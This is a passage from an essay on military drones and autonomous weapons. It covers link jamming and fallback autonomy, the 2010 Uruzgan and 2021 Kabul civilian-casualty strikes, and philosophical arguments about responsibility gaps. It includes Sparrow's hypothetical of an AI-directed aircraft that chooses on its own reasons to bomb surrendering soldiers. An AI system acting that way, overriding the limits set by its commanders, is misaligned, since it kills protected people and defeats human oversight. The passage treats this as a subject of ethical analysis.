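Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's other reason for direct control is the risk that an outsider will take over. This makes sense for things people do with their own hands out of habit, since paying attention makes it harder for anyone else to influence what they do. But drone pilots control their aircraft through a link that an enemy can reach, so the same risk can favour delegation when the machine is far away.

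Enemies can jam the link between a drone and its pilot by transmitting noise, so that the drone doesn't receive commands or the pilot doesn't receive video. They can also deceive the drone, for instance with false satellite-navigation signals that make it miscalculate its position, or try to hijack it by sending commands that it accepts as the pilot's own. Hijacking is the clearest case of an outsider taking over. Jamming usually achieves less because it doesn't let the enemy steer the drone, but the pilot still loses control.

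Jamming has become routine in Ukraine, where most strike drones depend on a continuous link to their operators. One answer is to replace the radio with a thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so radio jamming can't block them, and the drone sends out no radio signal that would reveal it. The pilot keeps direct control until impact. But the drone has to carry the weight of the spool, its range is limited by the length of the fibre, and the pilot loses it if the fibre snaps on a tree or a building.

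A drone can also fly the last stretch by itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile" autonomy and distinguishes two uses of it. Some weapons always make the final choice of target themselves, within narrow limits set by people. Others normally have an operator and guide themselves only if they lose the connection. Ukrainian firms have developed the second kind because of Russian jamming. One of them, TAF Drones, says its module allows precise targeting even when communication is lost or the target is moving.

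That is a manufacturer's description of its own product, and a planner would want results from trials under jamming. Wood and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting algorithm was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that these images would last a little over nine hours if played as a film at 24 frames a second, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. Running time is a crude measure, though, since 800,000 carefully chosen photographs could cover far more situations than nine hours of continuous film. A more informative measure would be how often the missile hits the right vehicle in places that don't appear in its training images.

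When a drone loses its link to the pilot and software takes over, the moral significance depends on what the software does next. If it continues towards a vehicle the pilot has already selected, the pilot has delegated only the flight, as with a homing missile. If it looks for a new target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. Anyone worried about a slippery slope can reasonably ask what would prevent a later update from letting the software choose targets as well as fly to them.

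Even the more limited fallback has a drawback. While the link works, the pilot can turn the drone away if a soldier surrenders or a child appears, but nobody can once the enemy jams the link. Jamming would probably make a drone without the fallback miss, but soldiers who jam a drone that has it may cut off the only person who could still have decided to spare them.

A weapon that needs no link is still vulnerable to interference. An enemy can fool a camera with a painted decoy, a covered tank or smoke, whether a pilot or a program is interpreting the picture. The F/A-18 shootdown began with interference that fooled the Patriot's radar, though no enemy had planned it. People can sometimes catch such errors by comparing the picture with other information, but they need working links to whoever has that information, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too few.

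### What a planner would need to know

A planner choosing between a manually controlled weapon and a more automated one needs to know how reliable each one is, how much time is available, and how secure the communications link is.

| What to find out | Direct control is the better choice if | Delegation is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability:** how often do the crew and the machine each hit the wrong thing, in the conditions expected? | The crew makes fewer or less harmful mistakes, especially where friends and civilians far outnumber targets | The machine makes fewer or less harmful mistakes, including in cases its designers did not foresee |
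| **Time:** how long does a practised crew need to notice a problem, check it and act? | The crew can finish before the harm becomes irreversible | The attack will be over before the crew could do anything useful |
| **Link:** how often will the enemy block or fake the crew's commands? | The link is secure, or a lost link makes the weapon fail harmlessly | The enemy often cuts the link, and the weapon can safely finish what a person started |

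A person who can't act soon enough adds nothing to safety, so it makes sense to check timing first. The planner should add up how long the crew takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide and send a command, plus any delay before the command takes effect. The total has to be shorter than the time until the weapon does something irreversible. It should come from exercises in which ordinary crews don't know when the fault will appear, because a crew that expects a fault will notice it sooner than one that has been watching an empty screen for hours.

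To interpret reliability figures, a planner has to compare the machine with the people who would otherwise do the job, in the same weather, with the same number of friendly aircraft or civilians nearby, and with an enemy trying to mislead both. The Patriot's record shows that a system can make very few mistakes per aircraft in the sky and still be wrong nearly a fifth of the times it fires.

The answers can conflict, and then the planner has to decide which kinds of failure are worse. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the chosen vehicle on 80 flights out of 100, and the enemy cuts the link on half of all flights. Flying by hand, the pilot will hit 40 vehicles in 100 flights, and 50 drones will crash before reaching a target. A module that takes over when the link fails might hit the chosen vehicle 60 percent of the time and some other vehicle 10 percent of the time. Adding it would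 raise the total from 40 hits to 70, but five drones would hit vehicles that nobody chose.

Most commanders would take the module on a front line where everything that moves is military. But five wrong vehicles may be far too many on a road that refugees are using, and a planner there could reasonably prefer the drone that crashes when it loses contact with its pilot.

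## What drone crews control, know and answer for

A planner who prefers a drone that can't attack without its pilot relies on the pilot to identify the right vehicle. In two American strikes in Afghanistan, in 2010 and 2021, the control links worked, people made every decision, and the missiles hit the vehicles their crews meant to hit, but everyone in those vehicles was a civilian. Military investigators' interviews with the people involved in both strikes make it possible to separate what each person controlled from what they knew.

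### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about 3 a.m. a dozen US special operations soldiers and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province where they expected to find a Taliban explosives factory. A few miles to the north, more than 30 people were setting out on a long drive in two SUVs and a pickup truck. The travellers included shopkeepers, students and families visiting relatives, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, which condenses a Los Angeles Times account. Holder (2021) adds in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that they were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, and travelled together in the dark for safety.

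An American gunship spotted the vehicles at about 5 a.m. and left half an hour later, short of fuel. The soldiers then depended on a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada. The crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours, and the pilot described them by radio to the soldiers' air controller. The captain commanding the soldiers had to decide whether to attack, but he could not see the vehicles himself. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, also watched the drone's video and sent the crew typed messages. Much of this is public because the Los Angeles Times obtained the official transcript under the Freedom of Information Act (Cloud, Moore and Welsh 2011, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*).

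At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV, and two minutes later they reported two. The Predator crew didn't believe it. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. He then told the air controller about a possible rifle and "two possible children". A non-commissioned officer later read the screeners' messages into the record, and they did not contain the word "possible", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on the investigators' interviews.

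Two hours later the pilot passed on the screeners' new count of 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The air controller asked how old the children were. The camera operator guessed about 12 without consulting the screeners, who then changed their report to a single adolescent. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By the end of the flight the crew had reported three rifles and the screeners had backed them up, but the vehicles contained no weapons.

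Where the vehicles were heading mattered as much as who was in them. Just before 7 a.m. two fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west instead of continuing south toward Khod. The Predator crew wondered whether they were leaving or circling round to attack the soldiers from the side. The lead screener thought they were leaving and wrote to the crew that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking anyone. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that the jets had spooked them. Nobody passed the screener's assessment to the air controller. The pilot later told investigators that he had made "the most conservative call", meaning the one that protected American soldiers. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had always taken a conservative call to mean holding fire.

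A military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar also had doubts. He looked at the video shortly after 8 a.m. and saw no hostile act or hostile intent. The vehicles were about eight miles from the soldiers and moving away. On his advice, his commander agreed to send helicopters to stop and search them. The lawyer was less clear under later questioning, when he said the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat all along. A colonel at a higher headquarters in Bagram was pressing for a strike because he thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod. He admitted to investigators that he had missed an icon on the video that showed their direction.

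The captain in Khod knew nothing of the plan to stop the vehicles. He had probably switched off his satellite equipment to save its batteries, so to reach him, headquarters would have had to message the Predator crew, who would have radioed the air controller, who would have asked the captain to turn on his phone. Intercepted radio traffic suggested fighters were gathering, and he feared they would surround him. He cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack. He said he had told Kandahar beforehand, but investigators couldn't confirm this because the transcripts of his reports stopped at 6:50. The officer on duty in Kandahar said he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

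The helicopter crews had been misinformed too. The captain had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached them, it described troops already in a fight. They couldn't see the Predator's video, and the air controller had told them to wait out of earshot to avoid alerting the people in the vehicles. Only the helicopters fired, launching Hellfire missiles and rockets at about 8:46. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the crews stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children.

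American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four. The official announcement, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, according to Holder. But he called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that they had ignored or downplayed signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He also found that the headquarters had failed to analyse the situation and that the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders of a battalion and a brigade, and admonished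 two junior ones. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew, but no one faced a court-martial.

Official blame therefore fell largely on people who had not fired a weapon. The announcement lists no failing by the helicopter crews, although they fired everything that hit the vehicles. Not blaming them is mostly fair, since they were responding to what they took for an emergency and had good reason to trust the soldiers who called them. But one could still expect more of them, because the lieutenant leading the two helicopters told investigators that the vehicles would have needed at least a couple of hours to reach Khod, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat.

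McHale also criticised the headquarters for waiting 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, so some officers may have been reprimanded partly for what they did after the strike. The reprimands are therefore an imperfect guide to who deserved blame for the deaths.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In late August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul's airport after the Taliban took the city. On 26 August, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans there. Over the following days, commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of them conflicting. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US forces in the region, told reporters in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that one recurring report concerned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

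At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August a white Corolla stopped at a compound that American intelligence had linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. As many as six Reapers were watching. Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California aid group called Nutrition and Education International, was driving the car, and he spent the day on errands and giving colleagues lifts. A strike cell in Qatar, the team that assessed possible targets, followed him for eight hours and misread much of what he did:

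- He collected a bag at the compound. It looked like a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used one.
- He and his colleagues loaded containers into the car. The watchers took these for explosives and thought the men were handling them "gingerly", as Airwars (2023) quotes from the declassified part of a military investigation. The New York Times later found that Ahmadi was collecting water, as he did on most working days.
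- He ended the day by backing into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come to it. He was home from work.

To reduce the risk to civilians, the strike cell chose to attack once the car was parked and to use a single missile set to explode inside it. The watchers reported two adult men in the courtyard. At 4:53 p.m. the missile hit the car and killed ten people, including seven children. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* gives the children's ages as 16, 10, 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2.

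Officials took the large fireball after the explosion as confirmation that the car had carried a bomb. In September, McKenzie said the fireball had more likely come from a propane tank behind the car. Analysts had reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to Common Dreams, quoting The New York Times. About six hours after the strike, Central Command acknowledged that civilians might have died, but three days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike righteous.

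The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified. The published summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), states that he found no violation of law, including the law of war, and attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and communication breakdowns. Said accepted that the people involved had believed the car was an imminent threat.

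Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports from Said's briefing that the teams operating the drones could add context only by typing it into a chat, much as the screeners in Florida had done eleven years earlier. A careful study of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but Said pointed out that the watchers had not had time to study it. According to declassified pages quoted by Airwars, trees and a roof overhang also blocked part of the view.

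McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, because his people had followed the car for eight hours, but he also said they lacked time to learn the target's usual pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours was long enough to record every stop Ahmadi made that day but too short to discover that he made such stops all the time. That fact would have saved him, but it concerned his other working days, so no camera over Kabul that afternoon could have shown it.

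At the September briefing McKenzie said he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". In December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that no one would face discipline, acting on recommendations from McKenzie and another general, Richard Clarke. The Pentagon investigator, Said, had found no criminal negligence by any individual. He called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021).

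That description may be accurate and someone may still be to blame, because commanders choose their processes. Somebody decided, or failed to notice, that the people flying the drones could contribute only through a chat window, and that nobody had the job of arguing that the driver might be innocent. The report is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether Said looked for the people responsible for these arrangements or how serious he thought their mistakes were. The decision to punish no one doesn't show that no one deserved punishment.

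### Hitting the right car and choosing the right car

The crew in the Kabul strike controlled the missile and hit the Corolla they were aiming at. A better pilot would have hit the same car, and so would an automated missile that someone had assigned to it. But the Americans did not know what was in the car, who was driving it or who was standing nearby.

The table sets out control and knowledge separately for the main roles. The last column covers only what officials made public.

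| Role | What they controlled | What they knew | What they answered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uruzgan:** Predator crew | The drone, its camera and what the captain heard about the video | The video and the screeners' doubts | Severe criticism and an Air Force investigation |
| **Uruzgan:** screeners | Their own messages to the crew | The video; they reported children and doubted the flanking, but missed the women | No announced penalty |
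| **Uruzgan:** captain in Khod | The decision to attack | Radio reports and intercepts, but no video | Criticism of his grasp of the situation |
| **Uruzgan:** helicopter crews | The missiles and rockets | What the soldiers told them, until they saw the clothing | No announced penalty |
| **Uruzgan:** headquarters | Advice, and the power to stop the strike if they heard of it in time | The video and, in Kandahar, the lawyer's doubts | Criticism; reprimands for some battalion and brigade leaders |
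| **Kabul:** drone crews | The aircraft, cameras and missile | The video, with too little of the wider picture | No discipline |
| **Kabul:** strike cell | The choice of car as a target | The video and many threat reports | Findings of error, but no discipline |
| **Kabul:** McKenzie | The command as a whole | What his staff reported | A public apology, but no discipline |

In Uruzgan, the people who fired the weapons knew the least about the target. The screeners and the lawyer had better reasons for doubt, but they had no power over the weapons and no direct way to reach the captain. The Predator crew did not fire their missile, but they pointed the camera and decided what to pass on, so they largely controlled what the captain could know. This gave them a form of power over the attack, which makes McHale's criticism of them reasonable.

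In both strikes, hours of observation made the watchers more confident in their first impression but no more accurate, because they counted neutral facts as evidence for it. When the travellers in Uruzgan stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator said that this was what the Taliban do. Other devout Afghans also pray at dawn, so the prayer should not have changed the crew's opinion.

Small errors of this kind add up quickly, and a longer flight gives a crew more chances to make them. Suppose a crew thinks at first there is one chance in three that a convoy is hostile. They then see five things that fighters and ordinary travellers are equally likely to do, but each time they judge the behaviour twice as likely to come from fighters. After the fifth, they will put the chance at 94 percent, although nothing they saw should have changed their estimate.

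Holder thinks the crew in Uruzgan searched the video for what the rules required, which was weapons, men of fighting age and a threatening movement, rather than really asking who the passengers were. He criticises them for looking for ways to make a strike lawful without seriously considering whether they had the wrong people, but he doesn't accuse them of deliberately targeting civilians. Holder admits that he can't generalise from one incident, and the screeners' objections show that some of those involved did look at the evidence differently. But his account explains how an investigation could find so many mistakes and no breach of the rules, since the crew had spent all morning trying to satisfy those rules.

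A person near the target can still add something. The captain had turned down help from the fast jets and wanted helicopters because their crews could fly low and slow and get a proper look at people. The helicopter crews did notice the women's clothing, which the Predator crew and the screeners had missed for hours, but only after they had begun to fire. If the air controller had sent them to look first, they might have called off the attack. A crew can have a closer view, and an instruction to use it, without steering the weapon by hand.

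### Whether distance excuses the operator

A drone operator may be thousands of miles from the people on the screen, and some philosophers think this weakens the operator's responsibility. *The Cubicle Warrior* (2010), by Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, makes a strong version of this argument. A cubicle warrior is someone who fights from behind a visual interface. Royakkers and van Est argue that screens, procedures and distance together train operators to dehumanise the enemy. In their view, operators then become morally disengaged, meaning they no longer feel the moral weight of killing, and so fail to grasp what they need to know to decide responsibly.

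Royakkers and van Est expected three developments to make this worse. Designers could sanitize the images of war that operators see, systems could take over moral judgments by advising what is permissible, and operators could have less time to decide. They conclude that it would no longer be reasonable to hold cubicle warriors responsible for their decisions.

The Uruzgan transcript contains many examples of moral disengagement. The camera operator called the vehicles a "sweet target", and when they struggled to ford a river, the pilot said he hoped the people in them would drown. After the strike, the crew joked about the men they saw trying to help the wounded.

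Distance can't explain why the crew misjudged the convoy, because the screeners were also in the United States, watching the same video, and judged it better. They reported children and doubted that the vehicles were flanking anyone. One screener told investigators that the crew's "desire to engage targets" got in the way of their assessments. The colonel in Bagram, Afghanistan, was closer but got the direction of travel wrong. This was only one morning, and the screeners also made mistakes, but the comparison suggests that people's jobs and what they wanted to happen mattered more than distance.

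Even if distance did cause the crew's disengagement, it would not excuse them, because they brushed aside a message on their screen reporting children and another disputing the threat. If an operator's training makes such carelessness likely, the people who designed the training share the blame with the operator. Royakkers and van Est's conclusion better fits the future they worried about, in which operators see only doctored pictures and cannot check them.

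Mark Coeckelbergh accepts part of their worry in *Drones, Information Technology, and Distance* (2013). He separates physical distance from moral distance, which grows when an attacker stops perceiving the other person as someone with a face and a vulnerable body. Fighting through a screen can hide that face and body, which removes a psychological barrier to killing. But Coeckelbergh thinks surveillance cameras can undo some of this effect through what he calls "empathic bridging". A crew may watch a man for days as he eats, works and plays with his children, until they begin to see him as a person again. By this measure, NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo, who saw nobody on the ground, may have been morally further from their victims than a drone crew on another continent.

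The crew in Uruzgan had several chances for empathy. Through the camera they watched people pray, repair a broken vehicle and help a child into an SUV, and they treated nearly all of it as suspicious or irrelevant. This doesn't refute Coeckelbergh, who claims only that cameras make empathy possible, but it suggests that a detailed picture is not enough. Less than half an hour after the attack, the same camera operator described a survivor as younger than an adolescent. It helped that the survivors were by then standing in the open, and probably also that they were trying to surrender, which the crew had not expected of Taliban fighters.

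Some experimental evidence suggests that distance makes killing easier. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017), in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior*, had people put insects into what they believed was a killing machine. Participants who operated the machine remotely over a video link killed more insects than those in the same room as it. The experiment isolates physical remoteness well, which no study of real crews can do because air forces don't assign people to drones at random.

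The experiment differs greatly from a military drone strike, though. The participants were not soldiers, they had no orders or rules of engagement, and killing an insect carries little of the guilt of killing a person. They also didn't spend hours observing the insects beforehand, which Coeckelbergh thinks might offset the effect of distance. Even if distance does make people more willing to kill, it doesn't reduce their responsibility in proportion, just as courts don't usually excuse people for violence because alcohol made them more willing to fight.

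Killing appears to trouble some remote operators, which one would not expect if they were thoroughly detached. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, and 4.3 percent reported a pattern severe enough to meet the diagnostic criteria. This is lower than the 10 to 18 percent that other studies had found among troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of under 1 percent in the operators' medical records. Many of those with symptoms had apparently not seen a doctor about them, or had not received the diagnosis.

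Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft from 2003 to 2011. Drone pilots had higher rates of mental health problems before adjustment, but the rates were similar once Otto and Webber accounted for age, time in service, deployments and earlier problems. Both kinds of pilot have a reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them flying, so the records may miss much of the distress in each group. The study is therefore more useful for comparing drone pilots with other pilots than for estimating how many drone pilots suffer.

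Neither study shows that killing caused the trouble. Drone crews work long and changing shifts, then drive home to their families, and that alone could wear people down. The Air Force asked 141 people in remote combat jobs more directly about their reactions to killing. Eyal Press reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2018 that three-quarters of them felt grief, remorse or sadness, many for a month or more. People who answer such a survey may not be typical of their colleagues, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators feel nothing.

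These figures are a poor guide to the pilots of first-person-view drones in Ukraine. The pilots often see a man's face in their goggles in the last second before the drone explodes, which should make the victim seem closer than he would through a Reaper's camera. They also live within range of enemy drones and artillery and lose friends to them. If such a pilot develops post-traumatic stress, researchers will struggle to tell whether the cause was killing or nearly dying. To separate the two, they would need to compare pilots with soldiers who face similar danger at the front but don't watch the people they kill.

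Operators' distress is good evidence that working through a screen doesn't always make people indifferent, but it is a poor measure of their responsibility. A sensor operator who relied on a careful but mistaken report may feel guilty for the rest of her life without having done anything wrong. The pilot in Uruzgan had less excuse, whatever he felt afterwards, because someone had told him about the children.

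## Whether someone can be responsible without direct control

After the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul, investigators could at least question the people who had made each decision. Some philosophers argue that if a machine had chosen the targets, there would have been a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias applied the term in 2004 to machines that adapt to their surroundings, so even their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. He held that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for its actions.

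Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine makes no mistake. It knows what it is doing and has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge when a machine does it, and his argument runs roughly like this:

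1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically no one who can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Unless they were negligent, the designers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either, because she did not control its choice.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
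5. There is no one else who could be responsible.
6. Therefore it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons.

The argument depends on the fifth premise, which Sparrow doesn't state and which is doubtful. Politicians approve weapons, officials certify them and staff officers decide where to use them.

Even if all its premises are true, Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than it seems to. He calls a weapon "autonomous" only if it acts on something like its own beliefs and values and revises them from experience. He thinks existing weapons that find their own targets are still comparable to artillery, which may also hit the wrong people. His argument would therefore not apply to a Harpy, which attacks any matching radar.

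Sparrow's argument does not require a person to steer the weapon. He accepts that having a person approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for some time. But he doubts that militaries would keep such a rule, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the link to that person.

### Whether someone must be to blame for every death

Sparrow defends his first premise mainly by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he argues, we treat them "like vermin". He thinks the families of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and why they happened. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts can't try war crimes if nobody can be identified as responsible for them. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that make it normal for nobody to be responsible.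 He thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

Simpson and Müller reply that people already accept some deaths for which no one is to blame. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, killing people. The money needed to make the bridge strong enough to survive could have done more good elsewhere, so the deaths are nobody's fault. The tolerance level they propose for weapons works the same way, so some civilians could die wrongly without anyone deserving blame.

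They then ask whether this distributes risk fairly, which they consider the more important question. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. About 11 people will die, but a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other half. About ten people will die, and everyone is safer than before, though not equally.

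Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the second policy. The soldiers who stay at home would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than they would from human soldiers. The weapons must achieve this reduction, and their makers must reduce the risk to civilians as far as the technology allows.

Their case depends on comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers fighting the same war. If having the weapons leads a government to attack a place it would otherwise have left alone, as Di Nucci fears with drones, the weapons increase the risk to civilians there. The policy then looks more like the one that endangers a million people for everyone else's benefit.

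But if the war would happen anyway, the reply considerably weakens Sparrow's premise. Simpson and Müller point out that a company selling a useful malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients it harms, even though the company is not to blame. Similarly, a government could investigate each wrongful death, explain it to the family and pay compensation. The family would then get much of what Sparrow says it is owed, though it might have nobody to blame.

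### Designers, children and machines

In Sparrow's example, the machine chooses to kill prisoners, so failure rates don't settle who is responsible. He gives two reasons for excusing the designers. If they warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway become responsible. And if the weapon learns from experience, its designers are no more responsible for what it does than parents are for what their children do after leaving home.

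Sparrow also compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions, so the adults who send them to fight don't fully control them, but children don't understand enough to be responsible for killing. He concludes that no one is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Few people would hesitate to hold Kony responsible for the resulting murders, because he and his lieutenants armed the children and led them into situations where unjust killing was likely. They add that it is negligent to give someone a task they aren't yet competent to do, even when the task itself is permissible. For example, a person who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes.

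They concede that children sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. The parents had not armed the boys or sent them anywhere, whereas every military that uses an autonomous weapon has armed it and sent it out.

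This answers Sparrow in cases where people knew, or should have known, that the weapon was not competent. But a weapon might pass every reasonable test, perform better than soldiers for years, and then bomb a column of prisoners. Nobody would have been negligent, and the case would start to look like the Bulger murder. So the responsibility gap may be real but much smaller than Sparrow thought, limited to killings that nobody could have foreseen or guarded against.

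Sparrow's premise that the machine itself cannot be held responsible is the least disputed. He considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks, but none of these would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that mattered morally. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a human's place would still put a person at risk. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) reaches the same conclusion on different grounds, arguing that robots have no consciousness and no real intentions, so they cannot have the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

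### Controlling a risk without choosing the target

Sparrow knows that armies hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officers accepted that risk by ordering the attack. He thinks an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its own targets, and the more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to punish an officer for the choice.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 with a slightly different example. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone mistakes enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender for legitimate targets and bombs them.

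Himmelreich uses a demanding definition of control. A commander controls whether something happens if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't. By this definition, she did not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, since on a similar patrol the drone might have missed them or found someone else. But she did control whether anyone in the region might be bombed, because the drone would have bombed nobody without her order.

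Himmelreich compares her with a killer who has two victims at his mercy and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer switches it on and it kills the first victim. The killer had no control over which victim died, but he is plainly responsible. Himmelreich thinks this is partly because the killer controlled whether one of them would die.

The killer wanted someone dead, and the commander did not want to kill prisoners. Himmelreich adds a case in which no one has bad intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and may owe the families an apology.

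Himmelreich describes the outcome that the drone's commander controls as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed". Taken literally, this is true whatever she does, but he explains in a note that the drone has been sent in either case. The outcome therefore depends on her only because it includes sending the drone. She controls whether to expose people to the risk, and that is what she has to answer for.

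Sparrow could object that he wanted someone to be responsible for the decision to kill these soldiers, and the commander is responsible only for a gamble that killed them. But armies accept this kind of responsibility for artillery, and Sparrow doesn't object to that. To treat the drone differently, he needs his principle that when an agent acts on its own goals, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That principle is too strong, because someone who pays for a murder is responsible for it, however freely the murderer accepted the job.

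The better objection is that Himmelreich finds someone who is answerable for every such bombing, but not always someone who is to blame. Himmelreich sets out to show only that a lack of control doesn't excuse the commander. Whether she is also to blame depends on things such as her evidence and how carefully she weighed it. If she had good evidence that the drone almost never mistakes surrendering soldiers for targets, she may have to explain her decision without deserving any blame for it.

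### The drunk driver and the political leader

A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time when a cyclist appears, but people still blame him for the crash. He is responsible because earlier in the evening he could have stopped drinking or left his car at home, and he knew what might happen if he did neither. A driver whose drink someone secretly spiked may be equally incapable at the wheel, but he made no blameworthy choice beforehand.

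Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio apply the same idea to their example of a political leader who approved autonomous drones but can't shut them down. They think she may still be responsible for what the drones do because, they argue, a person can be responsible for events beyond their control if they had some control over things that could reasonably have been expected to lead to those events.

How responsible she is depends on what she could have known and what she could have insisted on. If her advisers warned her that the drones could not recognise a surrender and that nobody could recall them, she is much like the drunk driver. If the manufacturer promised a shutdown button and secretly left it out, she is more like the driver whose drink was spiked. Her successor, who inherits the drones and can't stop them either, isn't responsible for her choice, but would become responsible for not trying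 to regain control.

The comparison with drunk driving is sometimes too harsh on the leader. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely, but approving autonomous drones might be right if there was good evidence that they would save civilians. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio note that people aren't culpable for everything they control, since they are sometimes justified in what they do. A leader who made a justified choice would have to answer for the deaths that followed, as the head of the mountain rescue team does, but she would not be culpable for them.

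Inherited guilt may also be less than the act warrants. Few people think a drunk driver who kills a cyclist has done something as bad as murder. Similarly, a pilot who deliberately bombs prisoners is a murderer, but a leader who recklessly approves a machine that does the same thing is guilty of recklessness at most. Sparrow could fairly object that the prisoners died in a deliberate massacre of which nobody is guilty.

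### Command responsibility

Courts have long held military superiors criminally responsible for killings they neither carried out nor ordered. *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes two grounds for convicting a commander: ordering a crime, which makes the commander directly responsible, and failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, which is known as command responsibility.

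The Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors* is Article 28 of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under it, a court can convict a military commander for crimes committed by forces under her effective command and control if:

- she knew, or owing to the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation; and
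- the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

The standard is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as ministers. A court can hold them responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

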